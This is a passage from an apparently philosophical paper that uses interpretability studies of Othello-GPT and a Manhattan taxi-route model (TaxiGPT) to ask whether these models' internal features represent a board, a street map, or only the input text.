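However, these similarities are between the models, not between a model and the board. Yuan and Søgaard also compared models trained on only 20,000 games. The two models that agreed best on random games, BART and Mistral, each chose an illegal move about a third of the time, so their close agreement can't show that either represents the board accurately.

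The source of the training games also matters. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes an earlier test of the version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games. The model sometimes accepted a move after one opening but rejected it after another that led to the same board. It also produced mostly invalid games when the experimenters replaced a small share of its moves with other legal ones. The version trained on random games didn't have these problems, perhaps because random play covers many more positions.

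Even that version gets worse late in the game. Cao and colleagues found that the total probability it gives to illegal moves grew to 7.1% by move 58. This is compatible with the much lower error rate Li and colleagues reported, because they counted only the model's first choice.

### Many local rules

A person could work out the board position by replaying the game and flipping discs after each move. Othello-GPT can't replay the game move by move because, as Nanda and colleagues point out, it has only eight layers and a game can last 60 moves.

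In 2024, researchers traced the Othello model's individual neurons and found many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board. One neuron becomes active when the latest move was A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, the next two squares in line. It shifts the model's representation of B4, C4 and D4 toward "yours", since the player who just moved is now the opponent. This shift is sometimes wrong, for example when the disc on B4 didn't need flipping, and later layers have to correct it. The rule doesn't apply to similar lines elsewhere on the board.

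In later layers, other neurons respond to arrangements of discs that make a particular move legal. Neurons in three of these layers detected about three quarters of the 1,036 arrangements very accurately. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) automates the search for rules like these by fitting a decision tree to describe when each neuron activates. The researchers who found the local rules think the model probably has no single procedure for computing the board, although they couldn't rule one out.

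Even if a model works out the board using many rough rules, it can still use the result as a single board. If we edit one disc in the model's representation, its predictions change for every move that depends on that disc. But these edits change only what is on a square, not how the features for different squares are related, so the 64 squares could still have arbitrary codes, just as a model could use codes for cities without having a map.

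*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) looked for the layout of the board in these features. It broke down the 192 probe directions, one for each combination of a square and a state, into a vector for each square, a vector for each state and a rule for combining the two. About 60% of the nearest neighbors of a square's vector belonged to squares that touch that square on the board.

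The number of rows and columns between two squares explained 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors were. When Lee and colleagues replaced the model's activations with random codes for the same boards, this distance still explained 24%. The tendency of certain squares to have the same owner can therefore produce some of the board's layout in the vectors, but the model's activations contain more of the layout than that tendency produces.

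Lee and colleagues don't claim that the model uses this layout, and the local rules suggest that it may not need to. The neuron for A4, B4, C4 and D4 is already connected to the right squares, so the model doesn't have to compare their vectors to determine that they form a line. If the whole model works this way, the correspondence with the board that it uses is mainly in its connections, and the gridlike arrangement of its features may be a by-product.

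### A limiting case

Models trained on random Othello games avoid several of the difficulties with colors and cities. The transcripts contain only moves, so the model has no human descriptions of the board to represent instead of the board itself. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) also emphasizes that the board changes with every move, so the model can't store it once as it could a fixed fact.

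The edits show that the model's predictions depend on its internal board. Whether those predictions succeed also depends on the actual board, because a move in a random Othello game is likely exactly when it is legal. Predicting the next move well is therefore the same as identifying the legal moves. By contrast, a model that answers "Warsaw" after Poland moves its capital gives a likely answer that is false.

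However, the board also isn't independent of the text in the way that a city's location is. The rules calculate each board from the one before it and the latest move:

board after move n = U(move n, board after move n − 1)

The starting position and the moves determine the whole board, so a critic can call the model's board features a summary of the input and conclude that their content is proximal, meaning that they represent the input rather than a board in the world. Similarly, a program that reads "3 + 4 + 2" and keeps a running total, ending at 9, doesn't seem to represent anything beyond the numbers.

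One reply is that the moves don't determine the board without the rules. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained a model on a mixture of standard Othello and a variant in which only the two outermost discs in a trapped line change color. Many transcripts are legal in both games but produce different boards. They found a small circuit that affects which rules the model applies, and used it to steer the model on these ambiguous transcripts. They then measured the probability the model gave to moves that are legal in only one of the games. Standard Othello's share of that probability was 0.48 without steering, 0.68 when the model was steered toward standard Othello and 0.01 when it was steered toward the variant. The tokens were the same in each case, so the model's board can't be a summary of those tokens alone. The critic can answer that it is still a summary of the tokens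 plus patterns in the training transcripts.

A better reply is that a state can be a function of the input without being about the input. For example, a belief based only on a friend's letter can be about a bridge, and the belief is false if the letter is wrong. This reply applies to Othello only if there is something the model's internal board could be wrong about even when it follows correctly from the transcript.

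Some features of games aren't determined by the transcript. Good moves are evidence that a chess player is strong, but a weak player can make the same moves. Karvonen's skill feature therefore can't just be the players' true skill calculated from the moves, although it might represent the quality of the moves to expect rather than the players themselves. In poker, which *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) discusses, the record of play may not reveal the hidden cards.

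### Discs, lamps and the state of the game

The model's internal board might represent the physical discs. A thought experiment can test this idea. In it, 64 lamps named a1 to h8 are scattered through the rooms of a house, and each lamp is off, red or blue. Two players have a list of which lamps form lines, and they switch on lamps and change their colors by the rules of Othello. Their transcripts would be the same as those of Othello players, so training on either set would produce the same model.

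The model's internal board would match the lamps as well as it matches the discs, and its predictions would be just as good. The match with the lamps would not be trivial in Newman's sense, because the lamp players actually follow the lines on the list. So neither the structure nor the model's use of it can make the model represent discs rather than lamps.

The history of the transcripts could still favor discs for the championship games. If people played those games with real discs, the discs helped cause the transcripts, while the lamps did not. But the main version of Othello-GPT was trained on random games generated by a program, so there were no discs for it to represent. The mine-and-yours features also fit discs poorly, because they follow a disc's role in the game rather than its color. A black disc that stays in place changes from "mine" to "yours" when the turn passes from Black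 to White.

If the record of a game contains a mistake, the real board can differ from the one the transcript implies. Suppose Black plays c4 but the scorekeeper writes d3. White replies c3, which is legal in either case. Black then plays c2, which is legal only on the real board. Othello-GPT should give c2 almost no probability. Its activations are wrong only if they represent the real discs rather than the recorded game. Its training did not favor representing the real discs, because the random games contained no such mistakes. A model trained on records with mistakes could predict better by using later moves to infer where the discs really were. If it did, that would be much stronger evidence that it represents something beyond the text.

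The second candidate is the abstract state of the game: which of the 64 positions are empty and which player holds each of the others. The discs and the lamps share this state, so the relabeled game doesn't count against it. On this reading, the token "d3" stands for a position with a certain role in the rules, whether a square or a lamp. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) treats the link between tokens and squares on a real board as a further convention.

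The published experiments already include a change in this convention. In standard Othello notation, the possible first moves are c4, d3, e6 and f5, but Li and colleagues list them as C5, D6, E3 and F4. Their board is therefore a mirror image of the standard one, which doesn't affect how well a model can learn the game.

Chawla and colleagues tested a more drastic relabeling by training one model on both standard Othello and a version with scrambled tokens. The two versions' probe directions were almost unrelated, with an average cosine of 0.03. Applying a single rotation to one set of directions raised the cosine to 0.98, compared with only 0.68 for shuffled directions. The model had evidently learned the same structure twice, with only the tokens connecting each copy to its own set of moves.

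### Two boards with the same legal moves

The third candidate is the set of legal continuations. On this view, the activations represent which tokens can come next, so their content is proximal. The openings d3 and c4 help test this, because they produce different boards but leave White with the same three replies, c3, c5 and e3. If White plays c3, Black can then play b3 or c4 only if the opening was d3, and c2 or d3 only if it was c4.

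A model that represented only the legal next moves would not need to distinguish the boards before White replies. It could compute Black's moves from the earlier tokens after c3. The accuracy of the probes is evidence against this account, because a list of legal moves doesn't determine who owns many of the discs. Cao and colleagues also found that probes can distinguish three kinds of illegal move, which a list of legal moves would not: moves onto occupied squares, moves that trap nothing and moves that only the opponent could make.

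But the model may not use every distinction that a probe can find. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested how models trained on Othello generalize to new tasks. They gave each board a random label of 0 or 1, trained the models further on a few examples, and tested them on other transcripts. A model that generalizes by board should give the same answer for any two transcripts that lead to the same board, and should not tend to group different boards together. The models did group different boards, and were more likely to give two of them the same answer if they had the same legal moves.

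Vafa and colleagues also trained models to output the board itself. Mamba, which has a different design from Othello-GPT, often got some squares wrong, but its incorrect boards frequently had exactly the same legal moves as the true boards. They conclude that such models often recover "enough of" the board to find the legal moves. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a similar grouping by legal moves inside a model trained on taxi routes.

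These results show which distinctions a model carries over most easily to a new task, but they don't rule out that its activations contain the board. Othello-GPT has to turn its board into a list of moves by the last layer, so further training might rely mostly on that list even if earlier layers contain the whole board.

The edits are better evidence about those earlier layers. Changing the owner of d4 after the opening d3 should remove one legal move and add three, while the same change on another board should affect different moves. Nanda and colleagues used the same vector for a given square and owner on many boards, and the predictions nearly always changed as the rules required. A vector that only made certain moves more likely would have had the same effect on every board. Lee and colleagues also changed several squares at once, with almost no errors. So in the layers where these edits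 work, the features represent who holds each square, and the model calculates the legal moves from them.

A defender of the third candidate could say that the features represent everything that can happen in the rest of the game, rather than just the next move. This is much harder to distinguish from the state of the game, because a difference between two boards usually affects some later move. Near the end of a game, however, there can be discs whose owner no longer affects any legal move. For example, two full boards both have no moves left, even if Black has won on one and White on the other.

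Nanda and colleagues found that probes recovered the board less accurately near the end of the game. If the errors are mostly about discs that can no longer affect a move, the model is tracking the board only as far as that helps it predict the transcript. If the model tracks those discs as well as the others, it represents the game in more detail than its task requires.

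## A street map inside a model that makes illegal turns

A model that nearly always predicts legal Othello moves gives us few errors to study. Errors matter because a state has content only if it could be wrong, and structural theories have trouble explaining how error is possible. If a structure represents whatever it matches, no map is ever mistaken, because a bad map of Manhattan is a perfect map of some other city, real or imaginary.

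Pero and Suárez (2015), in *Varieties of misrepresentation and homomorphism*, raise a related objection to the view that a scientific model represents its target by being homomorphic to it. They argue that this view can't account for misrepresentation, because if a distorted model no longer matches its target, the view can't distinguish it from something that never represented the target. The usual remedy is to determine the target by something other than the match. According to Shea, in *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement*, Ruth Millikan treats isomorphism as the basic representing relation and uses purposes to explain error. Once use or training has made Manhattan the target, each mismatch with Manhattan is an error. The map must still match Manhattan in part, though, because a map that never helped anyone would have no success to explain.

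A visitor with an accurate map will still get lost if she thinks she is on Broadway when she is on Fifth Avenue. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski explain a navigator's failure by a poor match between map and territory, but this visitor fails because of how she uses the map. Someone who sees only her route may not be able to tell whether the map was wrong or she misused it. Researchers have faced the same problem with a model trained on routes through Manhattan.

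### The map drawn from the model's routes

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues represented Manhattan as a network of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, with each street labeled with one of eight compass directions. Each training text gave an origin and a destination, listed the moves between them, such as "N NW NE", and ended with a stop token. The endpoints came from records of taxi rides, but a program generated the routes. They trained one model on shortest routes, another on shortest routes under varying traffic, and a third on 91 million random walks.

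Nearly every move the models predicted was legal, and 96% to 99% of their complete routes were valid. Linear probes could also read the taxi's current intersection from the activations more than 90% of the time.

A model's legal moves are weak evidence that it has an internal map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column can hold 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, regardless of the board, still makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

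They therefore devised a harder test. Two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination should allow the same continuations. They sampled 30 continuations after one route and checked whether, after the other route, the model gave every move in those continuations a probability above 1%. The random-walk model passed about half the time, and the other two models passed at most 10% of the time.

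They also drew the map implied by the random-walk model's routes. Their program fixed the true intersections in place and added the real street for each legal move. At an illegal move it invented a street, choosing the endpoint that made the most later moves legal. Some streets on the resulting map ran in impossible directions or needed flyovers. For comparison, the researchers randomly changed moves in correct routes at the model's error rate. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one, so they concluded that the model's map was incoherent rather than correct with a few errors.

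However, this comparison doesn't rule out that the model has a good map but misplaces the taxi on it. Changing one move in a correct route leaves the later moves intact, so adding a short false street can often repair the route. If the model misplaces the taxi, its later moves may suit a different part of the city, and the program then has to add a false street leading there.

The models also differed in how well they handled detours. The model trained on shortest routes produced valid routes 99% of the time, but this fell to 69% when random legal moves replaced 1% of its choices. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 74% of the time when random moves replaced 75% of its choices.

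### Planets and positions on a line

In their 2025 study, which also included Othello, Vafa and colleagues tested what models carry over to new tasks. They trained a model on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999. Newton's law determines these orbits from the force between a planet and its sun,

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

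where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers then trained the model further to predict the forces. The formulas that best fit its predictions were meaningless, and each sample of solar systems gave a different one.

A simpler experiment used sequences of steps left and right along a line. When the line had only two positions, models generalized to new tasks largely according to position, but this tendency weakened as the number of positions rose to five. Vafa and colleagues conclude that such models behave as if they had learned separate rules of thumb for each task.

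As with Othello, poor results on new tasks don't show that the model lacks the right structure, since the new training may not have used it. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that the reason for the failure on orbits remained unclear.

### Intersections, streets and a compass

Beckmann and colleagues averaged the activations of the random-walk model, which they call TaxiGPT, over many visits to each intersection. They then subtracted the average for all intersections, which left one direction per intersection. At layer 18, comparing an activation with these averages identified the taxi's current intersection 99.7% of the time.

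To test whether the model uses these features, the researchers chose pairs of intersections that were each one move from the same destination but required different moves to reach it. With the taxi at the first intersection, they subtracted that intersection's feature and added the second one's. In 93% of 200 cases, the model then chose the move that leads from the second intersection to the destination. It never did so without the edit, and it did so in only 8% of cases when they used the features of random intersections.

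Streets were tested by adding an intersection's feature, giving the model a move, and measuring which intersection's feature grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6% of 8,934 streets and in the top five for 93.3%. These links between features are more like the rat's place cells than a pattern of distances is, because one feature helps to activate the next.

Linear probes also identified the next intersection for 89.2% of legal moves from intersections not used to fit them. But as a smaller model trained, its score on the first street test fell while its probe score rose. Beckmann and colleagues therefore treat success on the first test as sufficient but not necessary evidence that a model encodes streets.

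Their edits change where the model represents the taxi, but not how it represents the streets. A more direct test of whether the model's success depends on its map would be to reroute one street in that map, so that going north from some intersection activates the wrong next intersection. If the model relies on the map, its routes should then fit a city with that street rerouted.

TaxiGPT chooses among legal moves using what the researchers call a goal compass. This is a plane in activation space where the angle gives the direction to the destination. When they set the angle, the taxi headed in that direction, with a median error of 18 degrees. When they removed the plane, more than 99% of moves were still legal, but the share of long trips that reached their destination fell from 94% to 23%.

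### How overlapping features cause illegal turns

TaxiGPT's activation space has 1,600 dimensions, so its 4,516 intersection features can't all be perpendicular. 244 dimensions contain 90% of the features' variation. The features therefore overlap, and activating one partly activates others. Researchers call this superposition. The cosine between a feature and its nearest neighbor averages 0.67.

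If the feature for the taxi's true intersection has a strength of 100, a neighbor's feature with a cosine of 0.67 to it has a strength of 67. Other activity in the same dimensions adds noise, which must favor the neighbor by more than 33 to make the neighbor's feature stronger. If the true feature's strength falls to 40, the neighbor's is about 27, and noise of just over 13 is enough.

The signal faded most when the taxi had made many moves but was still far from its destination. This combination was very rare in training, where trips typically began 9 moves from the destination. The trips used to reconstruct the map typically began 32 moves away. On trips like these, only 5.4% of positions were at least 60 moves into the trip and at least 20 moves from its end, but 57% of the departures from the street network happened at those positions.

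When the wrong intersection's feature is strongest, the model can choose a move that is legal there but illegal where the taxi is. Beckmann and colleagues caused such errors by strengthening the feature of a wrong intersection. With the strongest edit, 48% of the chosen moves were illegal at the taxi's true position, compared with 12% for edits along random directions. Every illegal move caused by strengthening an intersection's feature was legal at that intersection, so the model had misplaced the taxi on a map that was correct there.

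Some errors were more complicated. In about a quarter of the illegal moves on difficult trips, the true intersection's feature was still strongest, but weaker features for wrong intersections changed the model's choice. In 29%, the strongest wrong feature had little overlap with the true one.

Adding the correct intersection's feature after every move raised the share of trips that stayed on real streets from 91.5% to 97.3%. It removed a smaller share of the errors when the researchers forced the least likely legal move three quarters of the time, raising success from 63% to 72%. This edit strengthens the signal without removing the noise, so it may understate how many errors come from losing track of the taxi. The remaining errors could also have other causes.

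The researchers examined 146 pairs of routes from the test in which two routes lead to one intersection. In every pair, the model's activations correctly identified the shared intersection after both routes, even in the 94 pairs that failed, so the test does not measure whether the model recognizes the intersection. The problems arose later, during long continuations. The pass rate was 98% when the destination was at most four moves away and 17% when it was more than 60 moves away.

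The models trained on shortest routes still plausibly have faulty maps. Researchers could reliably identify only 17% of intersections from the activations of the better of the two. The models might store positions in another form, but they also handled detours badly. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), a model also trained to predict its own next internal state produced a reconstructed map closer to the real one. Beckmann and colleagues found that this model encoded streets better and lost track of the taxi less often than a similar model without the extra training. Either difference could have improved the map.

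### Alike in their turns or near on the map

Judging by the distances between its features, TaxiGPT has something more like a catalog of intersection types than a map. Intersections that are close together have somewhat similar features, but those with the same legal moves have more similar ones. Beckmann and colleagues sorted the features into 104 clusters and compared these with groups based on legal moves and groups based on location. On a scale where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means agreement no better than chance, the clusters scored 0.57 for legal moves and 0.19 for location.

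Although the model makes illegal turns, a linear probe recovers latitude and longitude with an R² of 0.99, compared with about 0.5 for an untrained network. The features also activate one another in an order that follows the streets. On Shea's account, it matters which of these relations the model uses. The street connections are the strongest candidate, since they determine which feature should come next. Beckmann and colleagues say they haven't shown that the model uses the coordinates.

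The clustering helps the model. When noise makes a similar feature strongest, the wrong intersection usually allows the same moves, so the next move stays legal. The model also draws on the taxi's earlier positions, which can correct the mistake a few moves later. A closer match between the features' distances and shared legal moves should therefore mean fewer illegal moves, which looks like success relevance. But there is no evidence that any step in the model responds to how close two features are. Similarly, if a pharmacist kept interchangeable drugs side by side, picking up a neighboring box by mistake would do no harm, even if nobody ever used the distances between boxes to learn anything.

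Models trained on other tasks also seem to arrange their features around what determines the next token. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* reports that a model trained on Sudoku solutions organizes the board by rows, columns and boxes, the units the rules apply to, instead of cell by cell. *Grid-World Representations in Transformers Reflect Predictive Geometry* (Brenner, Knösche and Scherf, 2026) suggests that the structure of a world and the geometry of the model's probabilities are deeply connected.

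TaxiGPT usually activates the correct next intersection, which it couldn't do if its features represented only which moves are legal. There are just 104 different sets of legal moves, and two intersections with the same set lead to different places.

### Manhattan or its street plan

TaxiGPT's map would fit any other city with the same street plan equally well. It would fit a version of the city stretched to twice its length just as well, provided the streets kept their compass labels, because the training texts list directions but no distances.

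The labels make it easier to match features to intersections, because each intersection has at most one street in any direction. Once we match one feature to its intersection, we can follow the same moves from both and match every other intersection we reach. The evenly spaced circle of months needed two starting matches. But this method only works within a city we have already chosen.

Beckmann and colleagues suggest that TaxiGPT meets the conditions of structural match and exploitation that philosophers have proposed. If it does, its training history is a reason to say it represents Manhattan rather than a distant replica, since the training routes derive from Manhattan's real streets. Random Othello games have no such link to real discs. However, training rewarded agreement with the researchers' network, which differs from the city in places. Where drivers can make a turn only when they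 arrive from one direction, the network splits the intersection in two. The researchers' features follow the network's intersections, including the split ones.

A defender of distal content can point out that a subway map may show one station as several platforms and still be a map of the city. But mapmakers correct a subway map when it disagrees with the city. If the street network had reversed a one-way street by mistake, training would have reinforced the error. On an account that defines the model's task by its training, the model's map would then be correct, even though anyone who followed it would drive the wrong way down that street. The evidence supports content about the network more strongly than content about Manhattan. This would change if training rewarded the model only when real cars completed its routes, because the model would then lose rewards for using the reversed street.
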